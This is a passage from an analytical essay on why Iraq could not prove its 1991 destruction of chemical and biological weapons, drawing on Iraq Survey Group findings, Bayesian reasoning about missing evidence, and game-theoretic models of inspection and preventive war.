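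The most useful captured document on this question was a letter that Husam Amin, the head of the Iraqi office that dealt with inspectors, wrote to Saddam's son Qusay in August 1995. Hussein Kamel had just fled to Jordan, and Amin listed the secrets Kamel might reveal. They included biological weapons work that Iraq had denied, and that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in the summer of 1991, not in the autumn of 1990 as it had declared. Amin mentioned no surviving chemical or biological weapons and no missiles. Because he was warning his own government, he had good reason to include them if he knew of any. He could still have been ignorant or mistaken, and he apparently got a figure for enriched uranium wrong. But unlike almost everything Iraq gave the UN, the letter was not written to persuade inspectors.

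The group also had a large collection of audio recordings of meetings that Saddam chaired. Translators were still working through them in March 2005, and Duelfer expected the recordings to add detail but no significant surprises. American researchers later made some of the recordings and papers available to scholars.

### The order to destroy

The group pieced together from the interviews how Iraq had decided what to hide. In the week after the Security Council adopted resolution 687, Amer al-Sa'adi, Kamel's senior deputy, called in the heads of the missile, chemical, nuclear and biological programmes. They brought inventories of their weapons, launchers, bulk agents and machinery, and recommendations about what to declare. The options they drew up ranged from declaring everything to hiding everything, on the grounds that the coalition claimed to have destroyed it all in the war. One or two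 of the options already included Iraq destroying the biological programme on its own.

In April 1991 Iraq had lists of what it owned. If Iraq had kept these lists and given them to UNSCOM, the inspectors would have had the baseline they spent seven years trying to reconstruct.

Mahmud Bilal, the scientist who supervised the destruction of the chemical and biological munitions, described what happened after Kay's inspection. At the end of June, General Amer Rashid contacted him and ordered him to destroy, within 48 hours, everything that was hidden. When Bilal replied that this was impossible, Rashid told him to use the resources of the air force and the missile force. Bilal gathered his colleagues from the Muthanna plant, went to the places where Iraq had stored the munitions, and began destroying them.

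The work took far longer than two days. Iraq destroyed most of the chemical weapons in July and the rest by the end of the year. But crews given a two-day deadline were unlikely to stop to record serial numbers. UNSCOM had concluded that Iraq chose its methods to prevent an accounting, and Bilal's story suggests that haste also explains some of the missing records. The intent to prevent an accounting is clearer for biological weapons. Rihab Taha, who ran the scientific work, said that in early May Kamel orally ordered the destruction of all biological agents and the documentation on them.

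Haste also led to oversights. Ten tonnes of a mustard gas precursor stayed in the city of Samarra for about a month after the other chemicals had gone, because everyone had forgotten it. Staff then burned it, and Iraq never declared it.

The Survey Group admitted that its heavy dependence on Bilal for its account of the destruction was a weakness in its analysis. Other witnesses confirmed parts of what he said, and UN inspectors had verified some of it years before. But Bilal also insisted that Iraq's declaration of the chemical munitions it had destroyed on its own was completely accurate, which he could not have known because the work was spread over so many sites.

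### Missiles and chemical weapons

The group judged, "with important reservations", that Iraq had destroyed almost all its long-range missiles in 1991. The reservations also applied to the biological weapons. Dangerous roads had kept the group from excavating and counting fragments, its witnesses had lied before, and analysts had not finished reading the captured documents.

Bilal gave the same total for the special warheads as Iraq's declarations had. He said Iraq had been able to change its figures for the anthrax warheads in 1998 because the staff who filled the warheads had kept no records, so nobody knew for certain how many had held each agent. If so, UNSCOM had been pressing for a number that nobody knew, and Iraq would have done better to admit this than to supply one.

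However, Iraq had lied about VX, which it had always denied putting into weapons. The Survey Group found that in 1988 Iraq had filled three aerial bombs with VX and dropped them on Iran, and had later told inspectors that the bombs were part of a storage test. This does not explain the VX products that laboratories reported on missile warheads, since Bilal maintained that the 20 secretly destroyed chemical warheads had all been binary nerve agent weapons. No one could measure how much VX Iraq had dumped, either.

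Iraq had sent about 1,024 chemical R-400 bombs to its airbases before the 1991 war, and the UN regarded them as accounted for. But several sources told the group that Iraq had used a small percentage of them against Shia rebels in the south in March 1991. An inspector who matches debris to a declared total can evidently accept a false history, at least when the missing share is small and the owner has a good reason to hide its use.

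Officials gave conflicting accounts of the 550 missing mustard shells. Most repeated the story that the shells had burned by accident near Karbala. But Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, the former head of the military industries, said that the Special Republican Guard still held all of them at Suwayrah in early 2003, and that a senior committee had decided to declare them shortly before the invasion. He was one of the few senior witnesses to say that Iraq had knowingly kept filled weapons. Amer Rashid agreed that the committee had discussed the shells in February or March 2003, but remembered a conversation about the fire. Amin did not remember any discussion of Suwayrah. The group interviewed officials extensively but could not reconcile the accounts, and it remained concerned about hundreds of chemical artillery rounds.

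### The R-400 biological bombs

The biological R-400s show how a gap can arise from a wrong baseline. UNMOVIC had accounted for all but 29 of the 157 bombs that Iraq said it had destroyed at al-Aziziyah. Bilal told the Survey Group that the figure of 157, which came from an officer's diary, was wrong. Iraq had made 200 casings for biological use, and he now thought that more of them had gone, still empty, to Muthanna, where UNSCOM had supervised their destruction in 1991.

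| Fate of the casings | Iraq in the late 1990s | Bilal after the war | UN inspectors' count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled, destroyed at al-Aziziyah | 157 | 133 or 134 | 128 |
| Empty, destroyed at Muthanna | 37 | 60 or 61 | 58 |
| Defective, thrown into a river | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 200 | 199 to 201 | 192 |

If Bilal is right, almost nothing is missing, and UNSCOM had watched the destruction of some of the bombs it later spent years looking for. He relied on a videotape of the work at Muthanna. Thirty of the bombs on the tape carried the black stripes that marked a biological weapon, and he believed the others had also been meant for biological use. That is plausible, because UNSCOM had found the markings unreliable, but it is also convenient, because it makes his count of the bombs add up.

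The Survey Group did not settle on one answer. In one part of its report it set out Bilal's balance, but in another it subtracted about 132 bombs from 157 and reported at least 25 unaccounted for. It thought only new documents or testimony could resolve the question, because investigators had already examined all the known physical evidence.

### The anthrax dumped near a palace

UNMOVIC was probably right to suspect, in March 2003, that Iraq had made far more anthrax than it declared. A former member of the programme told the Survey Group that Iraq had used about 550 kilograms of growth medium, which it had reported as lost, to make undeclared anthrax. Another witness said that production had continued past the end of 1990, until the day before the war began in January 1991. The group concluded that Iraq had probably concealed the production of thousands of litres, although it could not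 get other senior staff to confirm this.

UNMOVIC had also presumed that about 10,000 litres of anthrax escaped destruction. The Survey Group disagreed and saw only a very small chance that Iraq had kept any of the undeclared anthrax until 2003, but it had no evidence to prove either that some survived or that Iraq had destroyed it all.

Events at Radwaniyah, on the edge of Baghdad, partly explain the muddle. Iraq had told the UN that it kept all its leftover agent at the al-Hakam plant and destroyed it there. According to Taha, staff had moved some of the anthrax and botulinum toxin to a bungalow at Radwaniyah in April 1991. The agent should have gone back to al-Hakam, but her staff destroyed and disposed of it at Radwaniyah instead. The site was among Special Republican Guard barracks, within sight of one of Saddam's main palaces.

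The scientists said they had kept this secret chiefly because they were too frightened to tell the regime that they had dumped anthrax there, even though they had chemically deactivated it first. They also said that a new story would only have complicated matters with the UN and would not have changed the material balance. The well-known account of scientists hiding the dump out of fear of Saddam comes from the Survey Group's report, but it rests on the participants' own statements. The group never established how many of the scientists' superiors knew. Some evidence suggested that Ahmad Murtada, who headed their research centre, knew about it, but he denied this.

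The scientists' second reason for the deception was a poor one. UNSCOM had sampled the ground at al-Hakam and could not reconcile the results with the quantity Iraq said it had dumped. Other witnesses told the Survey Group that staff had dumped anthrax in the desert near Nibai and that three tonnes had been destroyed at al-Aziziyah. If even part of this is true, no test at al-Hakam could have matched Iraq's declaration, because much of the anthrax had never reached the ground there. With the truth, inspectors would still have lacked a total, but they would have known where else to dig. The Survey Group thought the deception had made it impossible for the UN to accept Iraq's account. The scientists kept it up until well after the invasion had removed Saddam Hussein from power.

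The group could not draw up a material balance for biological agent either. It did not know with confidence how much Iraq had made, put into weapons or destroyed. Of 47 mobile tanks and fermenters that Iraq had used or could have used for bulk agent, 22 were still missing. A participant remembered three tanks of anthrax at al-Aziziyah, but the range officer's logbook recorded the destruction of only two. Bilal said that parts of the third had turned up in excavations in early 2003, but others who were there did not confirm this.

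### The old munitions

From May 2004 the Survey Group recovered dozens of chemical munitions, all apparently from stocks that Iraq had made before the 1991 war. Insurgents had tried to use one of them, an artillery shell designed to mix sarin in flight, as a roadside bomb. The insurgents were probably not drawing on a secret reserve, since the group usually found such munitions singly or in small numbers and in poor condition. In one of its 2005 addenda, the group predicted that small numbers of degraded weapons would continue to turn up but would not pose a militarily significant threat.

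Between 2004 and 2011, US forces recovered almost 5,000 more chemical munitions from the 1980s. The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents, has published an American assessment from April 2006 whose title notes that chemical weapons "continue to be recovered".

These finds show that Iraq's declarations were incomplete or that its army had lost track of some shells, and probably both. This is not surprising given the programme's scale. UNMOVIC (2004) reported that Iraq used about 101,000 chemical munitions in combat between 1981 and 1988, and that its main plant delivered another 25,000 filled munitions to the armed forces before the 1991 war. The Survey Group could not tell whether Iraq had declared the munitions the group recovered, or had tried and failed to destroy them.

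The finds do not support the case that governments made for war in 2003. UNMOVIC had no evidence that Iraq had filled any chemical munitions after April 1991, and the shells that were found were scattered and corroded, not an arsenal kept ready for use. But the finds mean that the statement "Iraq had no chemical weapons" was never literally true. Iraq could not have made it true by ordering its officers to be honest, because no one in Baghdad knew where all the shells were.

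### Why Iraq destroyed in secret

The evidence about motives is weaker than the evidence about weapons. Five former officials each gave the Survey Group a different reason why Iraq hid weapons in April 1991: the embarrassment of a full declaration, future use, deterring the United States, fear of Iran and Israel, and the chance of a new war with Iran. Some were openly speculating, and several attributed the decisions to Kamel, who had died in 1996 and could not be questioned. The group thought Saddam was probably involved but could not be sure. Captured papers are only a partial check on this testimony, because the archive contains only what survived looting and the regime's own clearing of its offices, and a published selection of Saddam's recordings stops in 2001, before the final crisis.

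It is easier to explain why Iraq destroyed the weapons secretly than why it hid them in the first place. By the end of June 1991, Iraq had already submitted false declarations. To destroy the remaining weapons under supervision, it would have had to admit this to inspectors who had just caught it moving nuclear equipment, when, according to Bilal, officials feared renewed war with the United States. Destroying them secretly let Iraq get rid of the weapons without that admission. This explanation also fits Iraq's late and reluctant admissions in 1992 and 1995.

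### The cheater's dilemma

That choice left Iraq with a problem for the next twelve years. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that Iraq's leaders had to decide how much to reveal when neither course would end the sanctions. Admitting more proved that they had lied before and made the Security Council less likely to lift the sanctions, while further denial left the gaps in Iraq's account and the sanctions in place. The events of 1995 support her argument, because Iraq's largest confession led UNSCOM to abandon the favourable conclusions it had already reached on missiles and chemical weapons.

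Jafar Dhia Jafar, who led Iraq's nuclear programme, recalled that the rules Tariq Aziz had laid down to protect Iraq's credibility had the opposite effect: "One cover-up led to another, and another". He is quoted in *Harrer on Iraqi WMD* (2020), which draws on Gudrun Harrer's history of the nuclear inspections. Harrer gives the example of a carbon-fibre winding machine that inspectors seemed to have forgotten. If Iraq had admitted having it, they would have asked what else it had left out.

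The dilemma requires that Iraq still had something to reveal after it destroyed the weapons, and the Survey Group found that it did. Iraq had dropped VX on Iran, used nerve agent bombs against its own citizens in 1991, made far more anthrax than it admitted and dumped some of it at Radwaniyah. Disclosing these facts would not have given inspectors any weapons to destroy, but each disclosure would have exposed another lie, and two of the acts were atrocities.

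Braut-Hegghammer's Oxford lecture *Cheaters Dilemma* (2023) applied the argument to the last months before the war, when new admissions of old deceptions would have strengthened the case for invading. One report that reached the Survey Group closely fits this account. In late 2002, a few weeks before UNMOVIC arrived, staff in Amin's office were reportedly ordered to collect every document that showed a discrepancy between the munitions Iraq had made and those it had used or destroyed. They filled 16 boxes and sent them to the intelligence service to be hidden or disposed of. If the report is accurate, Iraq did have papers relevant to the inspectors' questions, and Straw's remark about an answer book was closer to the truth than Iraq's denials suggested. But Iraq evidently expected its enemies to treat the papers only as proof of deceit, even though they would also have documented the confusion.

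### Orders that subordinates did not carry out

The other half of Braut-Hegghammer's argument concerns a principal-agent problem, in which a leader gives orders to people who know things he does not and have their own interests. In August 1995 Saddam ordered full cooperation with the inspectors. Yet *Cheater's Dilemma*, the Belfer Center's summary of a seminar she gave, reports that Iraqi officials kept acting as if they had something to hide. Foreign governments assumed that such a brutal regime controlled its officials, so they mistook the officials' evasions for policy. Braut-Hegghammer argues that in 2002 and 2003, even as the threat of war grew, the regime had far more trouble making its subordinates cooperate than outsiders recognised.

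Radwaniyah is the clearest case in the Survey Group's report. If the scientists' superiors really did not know, Saddam could have ordered complete honesty and still sent the UN a false declaration. The regime also made honesty dangerous. In October 2002 Huwaysh reissued an order that held scientists personally responsible for any forbidden item the UN found. Vice President Taha Ramadan threatened more than 400 of them with dire consequences if inspectors discovered anything that delayed the end of sanctions. The order was presumably meant to clear out forbidden material, but it gave a scientist with an old file at home a strong reason to burn it rather than hand it in and explain why he had kept it.

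Disobedience cannot explain all of the concealment. If someone in authority ordered the 16 boxes hidden, the staff who hid them were following orders. Officials also hid foreign experts from the inspectors when inspections resumed, which looks more like an organised effort than frightened men acting on their own.

### Iran, sanctions and Saddam's own safety

Many writers have argued that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons, and theorists have built formal models of such deliberate ambiguity. The Iraq Survey Group found that he was convinced chemical weapons had stopped Iran's massed infantry in the 1980s and missile strikes on Tehran had forced Iran to accept a ceasefire. *Beware of Dog*, an essay that uses transcripts of the FBI's interrogation of Saddam, presents deterring Iran as a feasible explanation for his conduct.

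Fear of Iran is a good explanation for why Iraq kept missiles in the spring of 1991, but it has serious problems as an explanation for what came later. In 1992 Iraq told the UN that it had destroyed its missiles and chemical weapons, which would be odd if it wanted to keep Iran guessing. Until 1995 it also denied ever having had biological weapons, and it could not deter Iran with weapons it denied having built. Saddam may have welcomed Iran's uncertainty without having created it, and he may have presented a mistake as a plan when he described his strategy in captivity.

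Iraq also doubted that honesty would end the sanctions. In a captured recording, probably from June 1996, Saddam and his commanders discussed inspections and how the United States meant to keep the sanctions in place. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study of coercion, rates the promise of sanctions relief as highly credible in 1991 and moderately credible in 1995, and Iraq made concessions both times. It rates the promise as having little credibility in 1994 and from 1996 to 1998, when Iraq made no concessions. The exception was 2002, when Iraq readmitted the inspectors despite having little reason to expect relief, presumably because of the threat of invasion. The study also notes that Iraq no longer had a programme to give up by then.

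However, Saddam must still have had some hope that the sanctions would end. According to the Survey Group, he decided not to resume chemical weapons production because he wanted the sanctions lifted or made ineffective and because he feared attack. He may have expected the sanctions to collapse even if the Security Council never voted to lift them. A 2010 article in The Foreign Service Journal adds that he thought the United States must already know the true state of his programmes. If he believed that, he would have seen the inspectors' questions as a pretext and had little reason to answer them carefully.

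The political scientist Gregory Koblentz puts more weight on Saddam's personal safety. He argues that Iraq obstructed inspectors in the late 1990s to protect the security organisations that kept Saddam alive, and that foreign governments misread this as protection for weapons. The two motives were hard to tell apart because officers of the Special Republican Guard, which guarded Saddam, had also hidden the weapons documents in safe houses around Baghdad until 1995. To investigate concealment, UNSCOM had to investigate Saddam's bodyguards, and its findings would have been very useful to anyone planning a coup or an air strike.

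His fear had some basis. By early 1998 Iraq, which was intercepting the inspectors' calls and faxes, had learned that UNSCOM was cooperating with Israeli intelligence, and in January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had gathered intelligence through UNSCOM. Koblentz's argument explains very well why Iraq fought hardest over access to certain buildings, but it explains much less about the anthrax at Radwaniyah or the missing counts from 1991. Those questions remained unresolved even when Iraq let UNMOVIC into its sites, including Saddam's palaces, in the winter of 2002.

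## Formal models of a disarmament claim that cannot be proved

When a state cannot prove that it destroyed a weapon, an inspector has to judge how likely the weapon is to still exist. The inspector can calculate this exactly with probability theory, given estimates of how often honest and dishonest owners fail to produce proof. But this calculation takes the owner's conduct as given. Economists and political scientists have used game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, to explain why an owner with nothing to hide might refuse inspection, and why another state might attack without knowing what the owner has.

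### What missing proof is worth

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, and it is simplest with odds. The inspector starts with the odds that the owner kept the stock. He multiplies them by the probability of the evidence if the owner kept the stock, divided by its probability if the owner destroyed the stock. If the evidence is equally likely in both cases, the odds do not change.

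In an illustrative case, an inspector thinks it equally likely that an owner kept a stock or destroyed it without keeping records. An owner who kept it can never produce convincing proof of destruction. An owner who destroyed it fails to produce proof 80 per cent of the time and otherwise succeeds through a lucky excavation or a stray document. If the inspector asks for proof and gets none, the odds that the owner kept the stock increase by a factor of 1.25 (100 divided by 80), which raises the probability only from 50 per cent to about 56 per cent.

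If owners routinely record destruction, so that an honest one would lack proof only 5 per cent of the time, the odds that an owner without proof is dishonest rise to 20 to 1, a probability of about 95 per cent. The inspector receives nothing in either case, but an honest owner who normally keeps records is much less likely to have nothing to show.

Now suppose that the inspector searches the country and finds nothing, and that the search would have missed a retained stock 30 per cent of the time. Finding nothing multiplies the odds that the stock was retained by 0.3. Where the destruction went unrecorded, those odds fall from 1.25 to 0.375, a probability of about 27 per cent. The inspector is now more confident that the stock is gone than he was before he asked for proof.

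Such a search might work for missiles or tonnes of chemical agent, but a few litres of bacterial culture are much harder to find. If the search would miss a small stock 95 per cent of the time, finding nothing barely changes the probability that one exists.

| Evidence so far | Probability of a retained stock if destruction usually goes unrecorded | The same if owners usually record it |
|---|---|---|
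| None | 50% | 50% |
| Proof is missing | 56% | 95% |
| Proof is missing and a search for a large stock finds nothing | 27% | 86% |
| Proof is missing and a search for a small stock finds nothing | 54% | 95% |

The inspector may not know how large a retained stock would be. Suppose he begins with a 50 per cent chance that the owner destroyed everything, 25 per cent that he kept a large stock and 25 per cent that he kept a small one. After the missing proof (in the unrecorded case) and the empty search, the chance of a large stock falls to about 11 per cent, but the chance of a small one rises to about 33 per cent, even though the inspector has found nothing.

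In 1998, Butler and Aziz were in effect arguing about which column of the table described Iraq. Butler believed that Iraq was withholding documents, which would make missing proof very damaging to its claim. Iraq said it had kept none. Only evidence about how Iraqi officials kept records could settle this, not the length of the list of missing items.

The length of the list could also mislead people. UNMOVIC had 29 clusters of unresolved issues. Treating each as separate evidence and multiplying the odds of a hidden stock by 1.25 every time would raise its probability from 50 per cent to more than 99 per cent. But many of the gaps had a common cause, the decision in 1991 to destroy weapons without keeping proper records. Once an observer knows about that decision, a second gap that it explains adds very little evidence. Similarly, a second search as good as the first would reduce 27 per cent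 to about 10 per cent only if it had an independent chance of finding the stock. Inspectors who return to the same kinds of places will probably miss whatever they missed before.

The conclusion also depends on what the inspector believed at the start, so two people can reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree. An inspector who was 90 per cent sure that the owner had kept a large stock would still be 77 per cent sure after the same missing proof and the same empty search.

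### Why an unarmed state may refuse inspection

The owner chooses whether to be silent, but an inspector who uses Bayes' rule in this way assumes that silence has some fixed probability. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, Journal of Political Economy, 2008) analyses a game in which a country may prefer to leave others guessing even when it has no weapons.

The game has two players. A is a big power with advanced weapons, and B is a small power that starts without any. A knows privately how much it would gain by attacking. B knows privately whether it is "normal" or "crazy". A crazy B is not irrational, but it values the weapons more and might share them with terrorists. The players act in this order:

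1. A sends B a message, which costs nothing and does not bind A.
2. B decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail. Only B learns the outcome.
3. B decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes and cost B very little.
4. A decides whether to attack.

In slightly simplified notation, the payoffs are as follows.

| | B is armed | B is unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks | A gains *a* − *c*; B loses *L* − *g* | A gains *a*; B loses *L* |
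| A does not attack | A loses *d*; a crazy B gains something, a normal B nothing | Neither gains or loses |

Here *a* is A's benefit from attacking, *c* is A's extra loss from fighting an armed opponent, and *d* is the harm to A of leaving an armed B alone, which is greater if B is crazy. *L* is what B loses in an attack, and *g* is the part of that loss that weapons would prevent. B also pays for its weapons programme and for any inspection.

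A may be one of three types. A dove has a negative *a* and does not want to attack an unarmed country. A hawk attacks whether or not B is armed. An opportunist attacks if it knows that B is unarmed, but weapons deter it unless it has a special reason to think B is crazy.

Suppose B thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that A is a dove, a 25 per cent chance that it is an opportunist and a 25 per cent chance that it is a hawk. If inspections always reveal the truth, being armed cuts B's risk of attack from 50 per cent to 25 per cent. B will therefore always try to arm unless weapons are too expensive.

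If B never admits inspectors, A has to act without knowing whether B is armed. Some opportunists hold back because B might be, so the chance of attack is between 25 and 50 per cent. Baliga and Sjöström call this protection "deterrence by doubt". The chance of attack is the same whether or not B has weapons, because A can't tell. Weapons therefore help B only by reducing its losses if A attacks anyway. If they are expensive enough, a normal B will sometimes not buy them.

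An armed B refuses to let the inspectors in, even though doing so would deter the opportunists completely, because A might take the display as a sign that B is crazy and attack for that reason. Both full disclosure and full ambiguity can therefore be equilibria, in which neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour alone.

At some intermediate costs of arming, every type of A is better off when B stays ambiguous, because the lower risk that B will arm outweighs the lost information. If weapons are so expensive that a normal B would not buy them even under inspection, ambiguity cannot benefit A. If they are cheap, B will probably arm anyway, and opportunists would rather know whether it has. B may gain from ambiguity, but it may also lose, because some opportunists will attack an armed B by mistake when inspection would have deterred them.

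Another equilibrium can exist in which opportunists demand inspections and both hawks and doves send a conciliatory message. A hawk sends this message because it wants B to remain unarmed until the hawk attacks. If B thinks the message is too likely to come from a hawk, the message does not reassure B and this equilibrium disappears.

### How well the inspection game fits Iraq

Baliga and Sjöström had Iraq in mind. They cite an account in which Saddam refused to remove all doubt about his weapons because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. Their crazy type also resembles American officials' description of Iraq's government after September 2001 as one that might give its weapons to terrorists.

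However, the assumption that inspectors never make mistakes does not fit Iraq's case. In the game, an unarmed B can prove that it is unarmed at any time by admitting inspectors. Iraq could admit them and still be unable to prove what it had done in 1991. The model can explain why a state might not want to prove its innocence, but it does not cover a state that wants to and can't. The game also begins with a country that everyone knows to be unarmed, whereas Iraq began with a large arsenal and said that it had destroyed it.

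In 2002 Iraq did almost the opposite of what the game predicts. In the game, B admits inspectors after a tough message only if it has succeeded in arming, because opportunists would attack an unarmed B whether or not they had inspected it. Iraq received a very tough message and admitted inspectors even though it had no stockpile, probably because the United States was threatening to attack it for having weapons, not for lacking them.

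Baliga and Sjöström briefly consider a type of leader who fits that threat better, a "tough dove" who would leave an unarmed B alone but attack an armed one, even without any new reason to think B crazy. American and British ministers described their own position in roughly this way. An unarmed state facing such a leader would want to prove it had no weapons, so deterrence by doubt cannot explain why Iraq failed to do so by 2003.

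The model also leaves out the sanctions that penalized Iraq for refusing inspection. And Saddam may have wanted to deter Iran more than the power demanding the inspections. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, published in the Journal of Theoretical Politics, addresses this second problem by modeling two adversaries, one inclined to attack a weak country and the other to attack a country that is becoming strong. Ambiguity can be an equilibrium, depending on how hawkish both adversaries are and how accurate their intelligence is. Iran and the United States could fill the two roles, although Iraq's claim from 1992 that it had destroyed its weapons was hardly ambiguous.

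### Rewards that the owner does not believe in

Baliga and Sjöström also identify a problem that would remain even with perfect inspectors. Suppose that A promises not to attack B if inspectors find it unarmed. If A is an opportunist, it will want to break the promise once inspectors report that B is unarmed, because it then knows that an attack would be safe. B can foresee this, so it has no reason to trust the promise. In their model, A can partly solve the problem by not demanding an inspection, since an opportunist that does not know whether B is armed may be too cautious to attack.

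The same difficulty arises with promises to lift sanctions. Let *R* be the value of the reward, *p* the owner's estimate of the chance that he will get it, and *C* the harm he expects from disclosing, including any punishment for old lies. The owner discloses if *p* × *R* is greater than *C*. If the reward is worth 100 and the harm is 30, he needs to think he has more than a 30 per cent chance of getting the reward. At 20 per cent he stays silent, and doubling the promised reward would change his mind only if he thought he had more than a 15 per cent chance of getting the larger one.

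What an inspector can learn from silence depends on whether the state expects a reward for proving that it destroyed its weapons. If it does, a state with good evidence will normally produce it, so missing evidence is a reason for suspicion. If it does not, the state may withhold evidence it has. In the Bayesian example, an honest owner who never discloses presents no proof 100 per cent of the time instead of 80, so the inspector learns nothing from silence and the probability that the owner kept the stock stays at 50 per cent.

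An inspector who does not realise this can make the problem worse by treating silence as a sign of guilt and advising against the reward, which confirms the owner's belief that it would never come. Disclosure can also lower *p* directly, if each admission makes the other side less willing to grant the reward. Something like this happened in 1995, when Iraq's largest admissions led UNSCOM to withdraw its favourable conclusions.

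The calculation explains Iraq's withholding of documents much better than its failure to account for missing quantities. Iraq could release a notebook or a file when it expected something in return, but no reward could have made it disclose a count that nobody had made in 1991. The calculation also fits the 1990s better than early 2003, when the main incentive was avoiding an invasion. Iraq became more cooperative then, but to admit more, it would still have had to believe that doing so would make an attack less likely.

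### Preventive war without proof

Political scientists often explain war by starting with a puzzle that Fearon set out in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). War is costly and risky, so there should usually be a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting, and the theorist has to explain why they did not reach it. According to Lake and Wan's *Paradigm Shift* (2025), this view of war as a failure of bargaining has replaced an older one in which states simply seek victory.

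Bargaining can fail because one side has information that the other lacks, or because a state cannot bind itself to keep a promise later. A state that expects its rival to grow stronger may attack now because the rival cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. Earlier models treated such shifts as happening on their own, for instance through economic growth. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014, *International Organization*) instead lets a state choose whether to shift the balance by investing in weapons, which cost money immediately but become useful only later.

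In the model, there would be no war if the stronger state could see every investment the weaker state made in weapons. The stronger state could threaten to attack as soon as the weaker state began to build, so the weaker state would not waste its money. If some investments go undetected, the weaker state may try to finish its weapons in secret. The stronger state knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

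William Spaniel, then a doctoral candidate at the University of Rochester, reduced the core of the model to a game in which the two states choose without seeing each other's move. In the illustrative payoffs used here, the stronger state loses 20 if it goes to war and 100 if it lets the other state arm. The weaker state loses 40 by building weapons, gains 100 if it builds them without being attacked, and loses 100 in a war.

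| Stronger state's payoff, then weaker state's | Weaker state builds | Weaker state does not build |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger state attacks | −20, −140 | −20, −100 |
| Stronger state waits | −100, +60 | 0, 0 |

No pair of definite choices is stable. If the stronger state is sure to wait, the weaker one builds, and the stronger one would then want to attack. If the stronger state is sure to attack, building wastes money, and if the weaker state doesn't build, there is no reason to attack. In the only equilibrium, each state leaves the other uncertain. The weaker state builds 20 per cent of the time, so the stronger state's expected loss is 20 whether it attacks or waits. The stronger state attacks 60 per cent of the time, so the weaker state does equally well whether or not it builds.

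Each leader may be acting on a definite reason that the other cannot see, such as a private estimate of the costs, rather than choosing at random.

In this equilibrium, four out of five attacks hit a state that was not building anything. Debs and Monteiro call such wars "mistaken". If war cost 5 instead of 20, the weaker state would build only 5 per cent of the time, and 95 per cent of attacks would be mistaken. In *What Caused the Iraq War?*, Debs and Monteiro (2013) likewise argue that American military superiority and the fear of a nuclear Iraq made war attractive and also more likely to be a mistake.

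The game also shows why a fairly reassuring inspection might not prevent a war. With these payoffs, the stronger state does better to attack whenever it thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that the other is building weapons. If the 27 per cent that remained after accounting for the missing records and the empty search were the chance of a weapons programme, it would exceed that threshold. An official could believe that Iraq was probably disarmed and still favour an invasion without contradiction.

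Debs and Monteiro argue that this describes the United States after September 2001. The attacks made officials less confident that they would detect a threat in time and increased the harm they expected from a nuclear-armed Iraq. The model also helps explain why the United States attacked Iraq and not North Korea, which did have a nuclear weapons programme. A preventive war against North Korea would have harmed the United States and its allies far more, because North Korea could have inflicted heavy losses on them with conventional weapons.

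### Where the war model falls short

The model mainly concerns nuclear weapons, the part of Iraq's programme that inspectors understood best. Inspectors were much less certain about anthrax and VX, but those weapons would not have protected Iraq from invasion as a nuclear weapon might have. Debs and Monteiro can reply that officials worried about what Iraq might do next. In their answer to Spaniel, they wrote that the United States might have gone to war even if it had known that Iraq had no programme in March 2003, because it doubted that it could detect a later one.

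This reply makes the 1991 records less important than they seemed in the Security Council and strengthens the case for the long-term monitoring that the Amorim panel recommended.

Spaniel argues that inspections could have helped even without detecting everything. Inspectors make the cheapest and most obvious sites harder to use, so a state that still wants weapons has to pay more for them. In the illustrative game, raising the cost of building from 40 to 80 cuts the chance of attack from 60 to 20 per cent, and above 100 the weaker state has no reason to build. Higher costs also mean the state will accept a smaller concession in return for not arming. Spaniel adds that Iraq became much more cooperative in the weeks before the war and that the Bush administration ignored this. He thinks that was the time to negotiate if uncertainty had been the problem.

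Debs and Monteiro reply that Spaniel's own argument relies on uncertainty to explain war, and that Blix's reports remained ambiguous to the end. They are right that a few weeks of cooperation could not have made Iraq's programmes transparent. But Spaniel's point about costs still holds, because even imperfect inspections could make rearming slower and more expensive. Whether that would have been enough depends on how much longer inspections would have continued and American troops would have stayed nearby to enforce them.

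The political scientist David Lake raises a broader objection in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (International Security, 2010). He agrees that Iraq could not credibly commit to staying disarmed, but argues that the problem was insoluble partly because the Bush administration already believed Saddam to be uniquely evil, and partly because Saddam could not send a clear signal to several audiences at once. In Lake's view, the governments had deluded themselves as well as lacking information, and a theory of rational bargaining cannot explain this self-delusion.

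Lake's objection can be put in Bayesian terms. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that Iraq has kept its weapons will still be about 97 per cent sure after the missing proof and empty search in the example. If he also believes that Iraq could hide anything from any inspector, the search will not change his mind at all. Bayes' rule determines how he should revise his beliefs, but not whether his initial beliefs were justified.

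Lake later argued that everyone in the administration was convinced that Iraq was developing forbidden weapons, so there was no real uncertainty for the model to work on. Debs and Monteiro disagree, saying that officials were not certain that Iraq was arming but could not be certain that it was not. In the simplified game, a 27 per cent suspicion and a 99 per cent conviction both lead to an attack, so the decision to invade does not show who is right. A better test is whether officials became less worried when inspectors found nothing. In March 2003 Powell insisted that Iraq had underground facilities that inspectors had looked for and not found, which suggests that at least some of the public case did not change with the evidence, though a minister defending a policy may sound more certain than he is.

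Lake also objects that bargaining theory ignores domestic interest groups and the cost of governing a country after conquering it. The cost of governing matters here because the model's explanation depends on the war looking cheap. The invasion was fairly cheap by the standards of major wars, but the occupation was not. According to an article in the Washington Monthly, occupying and democratising Iraq had been part of the plan from the outset, which is hard to explain if the aim was only to stop a weapons programme. Debs and Monteiro accept that their model is not a complete account of the war and that it takes the administration's fear of a nuclear Iraq as given. If that fear was mostly a pretext, the model explains the argument for war better than the decision to go to war.

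## South Africa and Syria as comparisons

Iraq destroyed weapons without outside witnesses, kept few records, lied about what it had owned and obstructed inspectors, so its case alone cannot show which of these most damaged its credibility. South Africa took its nuclear weapons apart in secret and destroyed many of the documents, yet inspectors came to accept its account. Syria let inspectors verify the destruction of the chemical weapons it declared, but they could never confirm that it had declared everything.

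### How South Africa disarmed

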